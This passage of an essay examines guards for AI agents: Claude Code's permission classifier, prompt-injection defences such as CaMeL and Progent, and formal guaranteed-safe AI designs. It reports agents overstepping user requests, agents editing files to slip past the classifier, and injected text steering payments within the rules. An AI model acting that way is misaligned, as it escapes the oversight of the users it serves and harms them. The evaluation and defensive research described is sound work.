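In the earlier example, where the agent proposed something harmful at one step in 500, the guard was worth having if a harmful action was more than about five times as bad as a false stop. If a better model proposes something harmful at only one step in 5,000, a harmful action has to be about 53 times as bad as a false stop to justify the guard, and only one in 54 of the guard's refusals would be correct.

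This is a stronger argument against rules than Sutton's history, because it applies even to rules that work exactly as before. But it applies mainly to rules with many false stops. The airline's baggage gate, which was almost always wrong, would be the first one to remove. The cancellation gate was never wrong in the same audit, so its *f* may be close to zero, and it takes almost no time to run. It can be worth keeping even if the model almost never tries a forbidden cancellation.

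### A learned guard in Claude Code

A middle position is to keep the guard separate from the planner but use a model to apply the policy. The permission classifier in Claude Code is an unusually well-documented example. It blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6% of the same set.

Anthropic describes a process in three tiers. In the first, fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading files. In the second, another fixed rule lets the agent edit files inside the user's project. All other actions go to the classifier, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. Its instructions, written in ordinary English, list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting data irreversibly or sending it outside the organisation, and a few exceptions. Users can add to these in ordinary language, without programming a predicate.

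The classifier works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons step by step about the instructions and what the user asked for.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because prompt injections arrive through them. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

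| Test | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False stops | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed dangers | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed dangers | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. An explicit rule against overwriting history would have blocked that action, but it would also have blocked it for users who wanted it.

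In a much harsher independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear scope or level of risk. The agent attempted 253 changes, and 81.0% of those that should have been blocked went through. Over a third of the changes were edits to project files, which the fixed rule allowed without sending them to the classifier. The classifier examined 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and refusing 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

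Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. That is reasonable, since they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, but it also means the guard's error rate depends on the workload. The result doesn't favour explicit rules either, because a hand-written exemption caused part of the failure. When the usual command for a clean-up task wasn't available, agents edited the underlying files instead, and the exemption let those edits bypass the classifier.

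The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. It hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the system, and then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The same report contains evidence against leaving explicit rules to users. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules permitted any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. The automatic mode ignores such broad rules.

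Explicit prohibitions are still used, however. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code applies users' rules to deny an action or ask about it before the classifier sees it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, use the classifier but still ban the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. That fits the trade-off between missed dangers and false stops, since such a command can do great harm, while a false stop only means that an engineer has to run it by hand.

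### Cost and shared mistakes

A learned guard takes more computation and time to run than a rule. NOMOS compares compiled rules with its own rebuilt version of PolicyGuard, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before every change and checks it against a list drawn from the policy. The rebuilt PolicyGuard made 347 model calls over 250 simulated airline conversations and increased the running time by 74%. The compiled rules made no model calls and took microseconds per decision. Anthropic's two stages can reduce this overhead, because most actions need only a one-word answer. A learned guard may also behave differently when its model is replaced, and PolicyGuard's reported results were worse after such a change.

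Rules and models may be equally accurate when somebody has already established the facts. Ravindran and Deochake gave the same structured facts about tools and tasks to a set of logical rules, a program in ordinary code and a language model. All three judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. With only 20 scenarios, a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. Still, the result suggests that choosing the facts and the policy matters more than whether rules, code or a model applies them.

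A guard may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Harmful actions get through at a rate of *p* × *m*, where *p* is the rate at which the agent proposes them and *m* is the share of those proposals that the guard misses. This share can be higher than the guard's miss rate on a general test. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic leaks but 17% of the real cases in which Claude had overstepped. The real cases may have been harder to judge, but the classifier and the agent are both Claude models, so they may also misread a vague request in the same way.

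The study with human testers had two very different checkers, a classifier and people. Of 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier missed 116 and the people missed 910. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 100 commands would have got past both, and 110 did. This gives little sign that they tended to miss the same commands, but the people still caught only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, because they caught so few overall.

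An explicit rule fails in different ways from a model. It can't wrongly treat "clean up the PR" as consent, because it doesn't interpret the request. It fails when it lacks an exception or relies on wrong facts, so it can catch some of what a learned guard misses even if it is less accurate overall.

### Miles without a death

Every error rate given so far is an average over a particular set of cases, and it predicts future performance only if future cases are similar. For driving, this is a reasonable starting assumption, and engineers can work out how much driving they would need to estimate an error rate.

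In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, made the calculation for deaths. If a car has a probability *F* of a fatal failure in any mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be confident at level *C* that the true rate is no higher than *F*, the car needs enough clean miles for such a long run to be unlikely at that rate:

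1 − (1 − F)ⁿ = C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For 95% confidence,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and longer if any deaths occurred. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

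The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Every mile carries the same chance of a fatal failure, and a failure in one mile doesn't affect the next.
- The test miles have the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as the miles that the cars will drive later.
- The car doesn't change during the test.
- Somebody records every fatal failure.
- The human death rate used for comparison is accurate and covers similar driving.

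Real driving only roughly satisfies these conditions. A snowy night is more dangerous than a dry afternoon, and some companies test mostly in sunny cities. But engineers can correct for much of this, for example by counting snowy miles separately. Most other road users are trying to get somewhere, and very few look for situations that the car handles badly.

For ordinary mistakes, the same formula gives agents an advantage. To show with 95% confidence that an agent breaks the policy in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, the airline needs about 30,000 conversations without a violation. It can simulate these for a few cents to a few dollars each. If customers made only honest requests and the simulated requests resembled the real ones, the airline could reasonably drop a rule once the agent had passed such a test.

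### Attackers who choose the input

Prompt injection breaks the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. Suppose one in a million messages in ordinary traffic would make the agent send a customer's booking details to a stranger. An attacker who discovers such a message can send it repeatedly, and the agent will fail every time, although the agent has not changed. Its record of clean conversations is still accurate but no longer predicts how often it will fail.

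Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A guard that stops 99% of dangerous actions may be good enough against accidents but not against an attacker who can send 100 messages.

Cars also face this problem to some extent. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new cause of crashes, and a pedestrian can step out in front of a robotaxi on purpose. These cases also fall outside the mileage calculation. But most people a car encounters have no interest in causing a crash, whereas an agent that reads emails or web pages constantly takes in text that anybody could have written.

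Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models protected by the automatic mode. Without that mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without a guard and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

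These results support the claim that better models can replace rules, since the unguarded Claude models resisted nearly every attack. But Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test. A determined attacker would adapt them. The test also used a version of OpenAI's reviewer that OpenAI has since replaced.

### Two defences that don't depend on the wording

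Some researchers have looked for defences that work even if an attack fools the model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted material. As *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes it, CaMeL uses only the user's request to decide which steps to take and how data should pass between them, so untrusted data can't affect the order of the steps.

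Suppose Ana asks the agent to find the date of her meeting in an email and look up flights for that day. The plan has three steps: open the email, extract the date and search for flights. If the email also contains planted instructions to cancel her other bookings, the agent won't cancel them, however persuasive the instructions are, because the plan has no cancellation step. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, so a rule can check the data's origin before the agent uses it.

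But many tasks can't be planned in advance. If Ana asks the agent to do whatever the email says, the plan depends on untrusted text. According to *NOMOS*, CaMeL reduces successful attacks to zero for some models but lowers the share of tasks completed by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. In the main configuration, the share falls from 84% to 77%. Developers also have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL, whereas a gate fits between an existing agent and its tools.

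Progent is such a gate, with rules that change from task to task. They allow or forbid calls much as Cedar policies do, and refuse by default. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request alone. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes. For instance, if the agent finds out that Ana's Slack name is "ana", the new rules might allow messages only to that name.

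The danger is that the model which updates the rules reads the same untrusted text as the agent. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules before it applies them. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, Progent accepts new rules P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that they allow nothing that the old ones did not. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, searches for a call that P′ would allow and P would block. If it finds one, the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can never grow without approval, whatever the model reads.

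In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, messages and office work, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The success rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell only slightly, from 79.4% to 76.3%. When NOMOS's developers ran Progent with a smaller model, the success rate fell by more and more of the attacks succeeded.

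The 1.0% doesn't test the proof, however, because Shi and colleagues had Progent automatically approve every proposed expansion, as a worst case. The set of allowed calls could therefore grow freely, and the protection came from the language model's skill in writing rules. The model wrote the first set of rules before it saw any untrusted text, and those rules alone cut successful attacks to 2.5%. When people reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewers had few decisions to make, but the studies of permission prompts suggest that ordinary users might approve many expansions that they shouldn't.

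*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of Progent, apparently of an earlier version. According to the paper, Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, but people make mistakes writing them, and planted text could lead an update to relax them. The solver now detects that kind of update, but it can't verify that the original rules were right.

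Better models and explicit limits also work well together. Without help, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most AgentDojo attacks, but 6.8% succeeded. Adding Progent's rules lowered that to 0.5%, a reduction of more than 90%.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

A defender of learned guards can reply that rules also fail when the attacker wants something the rules permit. Shi and colleagues accept this and exclude such attacks from Progent's aims. Their example is an attacker who gets an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options. Suppose Ana asks for any evening flight under $400. If planted text steers the agent to a $390 ticket when a $250 one was available, every call still obeys the rules. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes to the user, so it can't stop a false answer.

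This has happened in tests. The NOMOS rules for banking allow payments to anyone the user has named or paid before. They stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent the money the attacker had asked for to someone the user had paid before, so the user lost money even though the attacker gained nothing. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 cases.

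The airline could narrow the rules, for example by allowing only the cheapest evening flight, but Ana might prefer to pay more for a direct one. A learned guard suits this problem better because it can compare the purchase with what she asked for. But it can be wrong about what she wanted, and an attacker may be able to influence it through any text it reads.

Explicit rules are better at limiting how much an attacker can take. Suppose the airline limits each refund to $500 and allows one per booking. An attacker who gains complete control of the agent could still collect $100,000 from 200 bookings without breaking either rule. If the airline also limits the total of refunds that no person has approved to $5,000 a day, the attacker can take no more than that in refunds each day. But the limit would also delay refunds owed to customers when a storm cancels many flights.

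## Designs that promise a proof of safety

A daily limit on refunds caps one kind of loss, but somebody has to think of that loss first. Some researchers want a general mathematical bound on the harm an AI system can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with this aim, called guaranteed-safe AI.

They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A driverless car's test results can become outdated if other drivers get used to the car and drive more aggressively around it. They take hope from civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but fewer than 0.4% a decade fail now that engineers have a better theory of structures.

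### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed-safe design has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of what each of the AI's outputs would cause. It has to cover every effect that matters for safety, and where its builders are unsure, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. The specification defines which effects are acceptable and at what level of risk. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model and produces a certificate that others can check.

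For Ana's rebooking, the specification might require the chance of leaving a customer without a ticket to stay below one in a million. The world model would describe how payments fail, how connections drop and how fast seats sell. The verifier could easily approve a plan that buys the evening ticket before cancelling the morning one, but to approve the reverse order it would need a reliable limit on how quickly the evening flight could sell out.

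A policy engine can check whether a cancellation is permitted, but it can't predict whether Ana will end up stranded. The verifier needs the world model for that. Because the verifier checks only the plan, nobody has to understand the network that proposed it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that in many areas modelling the world will be easier than understanding the network, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

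They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Bottom grade | Some grades in between | Top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 1: an opaque trained simulator; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited; 4: a model with a proof that it soundly simplifies physical laws | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
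| Specification (0–7) | None | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 1: improvised tests; 4: automated attempts to provoke failures; 8: tests with a known limit on what they have missed; 9: a sound upper bound on the chance of failure | The same bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

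In their view, strong guarantees need a verifier at grade 8 or higher. The permission classifier in Claude Code has a specification at about grade 2, and a Cedar policy is at about grade 3.

A system can do well on one scale and badly on another. For example, a rule against paying unknown accounts holds whatever happens outside the computer. It needs no world model, so it belongs at the top of the world-model scale, but it covers only a small part of what people mean by safety.

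### How much of the world a guarantee has to describe

How hard a guarantee is to prove depends largely on how much of the world the proof has to describe. "No payment to an unknown account" is a property of one call, so its proof has to describe only the call, the list of known accounts and the program that compares them. It can ignore who owns the accounts and what they do with the money. The proof of LeanGuard's theorem about permitted calls needs to describe almost as little, although the theorem also covers the agent's earlier actions.

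"The database never loses a record" is a property of a whole computer system over time. Engineers usually prove such a claim with an invariant, a condition I that holds in the starting state s₀ and survives every operation:

I(s₀) is true, and if I(s) is true and an operation leads from s to s′, then I(s′) is true.

If an invariant holds in a system's initial state and every operation preserves it, then by induction it holds in every state the system can reach. Suppose an airline is moving its bookings to a new database, and the invariant is that every booking exists in at least one of the two databases. Copying a booking preserves the invariant, and so does deleting the old record, as long as the copy is complete. The proof has to describe every operation that can touch a booking, including what happens if the power fails halfway through. If a disk reports that it has saved the copy before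 it really has, a power cut can still destroy the booking.

"Nobody comes to harm" is a claim about the wider world. The agent might cancel a reservation correctly and leave the database in order, but the customer might still miss a hospital appointment as a result. To prove that no cancellation ever harms anyone, the airline would need a model of its customers' lives and an exact definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems when they discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They also warn that a convenient substitute measure (here, perhaps the number of complaints) can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it.

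The safe-distance proof for cars covers more of the world than the guarantee about database records but less than the guarantee about harm. It concerns physical objects, but its model contains only the gap between two cars, their speeds, a response time and three limits on acceleration and braking.

The model also avoids predicting what the driver in front will do. It allows for braking at any rate up to an assumed maximum. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour in general. The world model would contain a set of things a person might do, and the verifier would check the specification against all of them. In driving, the worst case in the set is mild enough that the car can keep about 40 metres back and carry on.

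A message to a customer has no comparable worst case. If the model allows for every possible reaction to a message, including dangerous ones, the only agent that passes is one that sends no messages. Excluding the dangerous reactions would require a reliable limit on how people respond to words, and psychology has no equivalent of a car's maximum braking rate. The driving proof is therefore evidence that engineers can prove things about the physical world when a few measurable quantities determine the harm, but not that they could do the same for harm in general.

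For a complete driverless car, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes much more than the distance formula: a ranked set of rules, models of other road users, the weather and human preferences, and a smaller core of rules for situations outside the planned scenarios. The researchers expect to learn some of these models from data, so the proof would depend on components that have their own error rates.

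### A proof that covers anything the model might output

The most developed proofs for agents are near the easier end of the scale. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) leaves the language model out of the proof and verifies the framework around it, the software that runs the agent's loop and carries out its actions.

These designs represent the model as a procedure with no body that may return any value of a permitted type. If the permitted actions are `cancel(id)` and `reply(text)`, the proof has to hold for every booking number and every text. It therefore holds whether the model is clever, badly trained or influenced by planted instructions. Even an attacker who can fool the model every time can only make it return values that the proof already covers.

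The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. An abstract one defines safe behaviour at the boundary between the agent and the outside world, and a concrete one describes how the framework operates. Moon and Varshney prove that the two start in matching states and that every concrete step has a matching abstract step for the same action. They also prove that if the abstract step is safe, so is the concrete one. Suppose the framework is in state sᵢ, the model proposes action aᵢ, the framework produces the effect eᵢ, and the next state is sᵢ₊₁. If Π is the policy, the theorem is

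for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i.

A refused action counts as a step with no effect.

They applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, and proved that it reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops within a set number of steps. They believe this is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Dafny's compiler turns the verified program into Python.

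Such proofs have traditionally taken specialists a lot of work. Here, two Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. In four runs on two example agents, each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

The proof assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the framework, and that Dafny's verifier and compiler work correctly. It doesn't cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware, and it can't establish that the agent's replies are true. Moon and Varshney also point out that if a framework offers a general command shell, the guarantee shrinks to what anyone can prove about the shell. They recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox as well.

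The policy may also fail to express what its author meant. In the theorem, the rule about files tests whether a file's path starts with the path of the chosen folder. If that test compares plain text, the path `/work/../private/keys` passes for the folder `/work`, even though the two dots mean "go up one level" and the file is actually in `/private`. Unless other code resolves the dots first, the agent could read a private file without contradicting the theorem.

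One of the paper's own experiments produced a rule that did nothing. The second example agent was supposed to open only approved documents, but the specification template had places for files and tools and none for documents. When the AI writing the specification was not given the agent's code, it treated documents as tools, and the rule worked. When it was given the code, it identified the mismatch and recorded no tool calls. The rule required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list, so it was always satisfied when no calls were recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic quality checks.

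### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Every guarantee of this kind has the form "if the model of the world is right, the chance of failure is at most *p*". Let *q* be the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall chance of harm is then at most

*p* + *q*

Suppose the verifier proves a failure chance of one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. The bound on the total chance of failure is then 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or about 1%. Lowering the proven failure chance to one in a billion would leave the bound at about 1%, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would lower it to about 0.5%.

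This figure is an upper bound, because it assumes that harm follows every time the model is wrong. If harm followed only one time in ten, the figure would be about 0.1%, which is still a thousand times the chance that the verifier proved.

The value of *q* has to come from experience. Showing with 95% confidence that a world model fails in fewer than one use in a million takes about three million uses without a failure, by the calculation that RAND's researchers used for miles without a death. Developers who have a proof therefore still need testing, but what they need to test is the world model. That can be a real saving. A car company has to repeat its test drives when it changes its planner, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to check many AI systems against the same specifications at little extra cost.

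The saving is smaller if new AI systems behave in new ways. A planner that searches hard for plans the verifier will accept may find errors in the world model, since an error can make a bad plan look safe. A world model that is wrong in 1% of ordinary cases could then be wrong in a much larger share of the cases the planner selects.

A proof of safety guarantees less as a task gets longer. If the model the proof relies on has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a perfect proof stays within its specification for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps and about 90% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a short period and then verifying it again, which makes each proof easier. But ten periods of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one period of 1,000, unless a check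 between periods reveals that the model has gone wrong.

The same sum applies to the proof about PocketFlow. Its *p* is zero, so the bound is the chance that an assumption fails. Engineers can at least examine those assumptions, for instance by looking for another route from the agent to the network, but they can still miss something. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux operating system that let an ordinary program gain full control of the computer. It had existed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed in April 2026.

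### Dickson's argument and the replies to it

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which appeared a few months after the proposal, makes the most detailed case against these designs. It argues roughly as follows.

1. A proof applies to symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model behind it.
2. The most serious AI threats involve bodies, minds and societies, which are too complex to model precisely.
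3. Even with a good model, nobody could collect the data needed to start it off.
4. AI will not solve these modelling problems until it is already dangerous.
5. People who rely on a proof can't easily confirm that it describes the machine in front of them.
6. So proofs will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

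Dickson's example of the gap between symbols and the world is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. About half of those missions have failed, so on those figures perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

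Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that a useful model can be conservative instead of exact. For example, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. Another reader, Martínez Suñé, objects to Dickson's suggestion that the proponents promise a failure rate of zero, since their specifications can allow for some probability of harm. That correction is fair, but it doesn't affect the first premise. We can be sure that the temperature will stay below 50 only if the model includes everything that could push it higher, and *q* in the calculation above represents the doubt about whether it does.

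One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build conservative models that are also useful. The commenter adds that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its developers believed they had a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, so monitoring is still useful. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup if the two differ. In a design Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety. Like the safe gap between two cars, this design depends on having a safe way to stop, which an agent may not have.

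The dispute about complexity centres on DNA. The original proposal includes DNA-making machines that would block dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating an entire human body. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

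Ammann replies that a narrower question would do. A virus has to get into human cells to infect anyone, so the verifier could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of those cells. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect people. She accepts that this test would cause false stops by blocking some helpful gene therapies. It would also miss other dangers, such as a sequence that codes for a toxin. Her reply shows how a conservative model can replace an impossible simulation with a very difficult one, but the guarantee shrinks from "this DNA is harmless" to "this virus can't enter a human cell".

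She also recommends the approach only for well-understood systems, such as power grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it. She thus concedes much of Dickson's second premise, since misinformation from chatbots was one of his main examples.

Ammann nevertheless wants the approach to contain AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy asks how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology. Ammann's post partly answers this by proposing to restrict what the AI can communicate. If a problem has exactly one correct solution and the verifier can prove it, the AI can only give that solution or decline, so it has almost no room to communicate anything else. The commenter then asks how much economically valuable work has that form. A mathematical proof might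 have it, but a conversation with an airline customer doesn't.

On data, Dickson points to a 2024 project in which Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 billion terabytes. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete data. The safe-distance proof supports her, but her own example is weaker. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot plays well enough to beat most people. The simulation is useful but offers no guarantee because, as she notes, nobody has proved a limit on its error.

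The replies to Dickson about AI assistance are strongest for software. Dickson agrees that AI will help people find proofs but doubts that it will help them model the systems involved. Ammann cites a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, but this is progress in finding proofs, which Dickson already expected. *Containment Verification* is better evidence against him, because AI without superhuman abilities wrote the description of the system and its specifications as well as the proof. But the system was a small program whose behaviour is fixed by its source code, and a biological virus has no such code. One of the specifications also contained an empty rule.

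Dickson's final premise matters more to some users than to others. An airline that guards its own agent controls the computers and can check which program is running. A customer who receives a certificate over the internet can't check this, and neither can a government trying to confirm what another country's AI systems are doing. Ammann suggests using cryptographic signatures to link a certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware, but people would then have to trust the hardware too.

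The critics see value in verified software. Dickson expects it to make power plants and cars more reliable, and Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to produce it. But Hatfield-Dodds objects to treating it as a substitute for research on AI safety, and he thinks a world that used only such tools instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. Ammann presents her approach as one part of a larger portfolio. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether conservative models of infrastructure and biology will be good enough, soon enough, to justify the investment.

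### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is paying for a test of these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped that success would persuade others to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

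Shortly before applications closed, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI into tools for writing and checking proofs.

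Sutton's bitter lesson fits this decision quite well. General models made the specialised proof-writer unnecessary, but the programme still calls for an explicit checker to judge the proofs those models write. Ammann makes the same distinction in her reply to critics, where she reads the lesson as an argument against hand-coded shortcuts, not against using learning and search to produce proofs.

The second change is political. Ammann, the programme's new director, writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall's guarantee concerns the behaviour of a computer system,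 so it needs a much smaller world model than controlling a power grid would. The thesis still lists grid balancing and clinical trial design among the longer-term applications.

The programme appears not to have demonstrated a powerful AI system working under a guarantee about the physical world. In May 2026 it had committed all its funding for tools but not all its funding for applications, and ARIA was inviting bids on its *Safeguarded AI* page until 1 July. The programme's main precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme that showed about a decade ago that verification can make software meaningfully more secure.

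Ammann expects AI to write so many proofs that people will have to focus on the specifications and assumptions behind them. In one example she cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program that would have taken human engineers between two and 17 weeks. Part of the money for tools therefore goes to software that helps people question a specification, for instance by showing them unexpected cases it permits. Such a tool would have to detect that a rule about approved documents never applies to any document.
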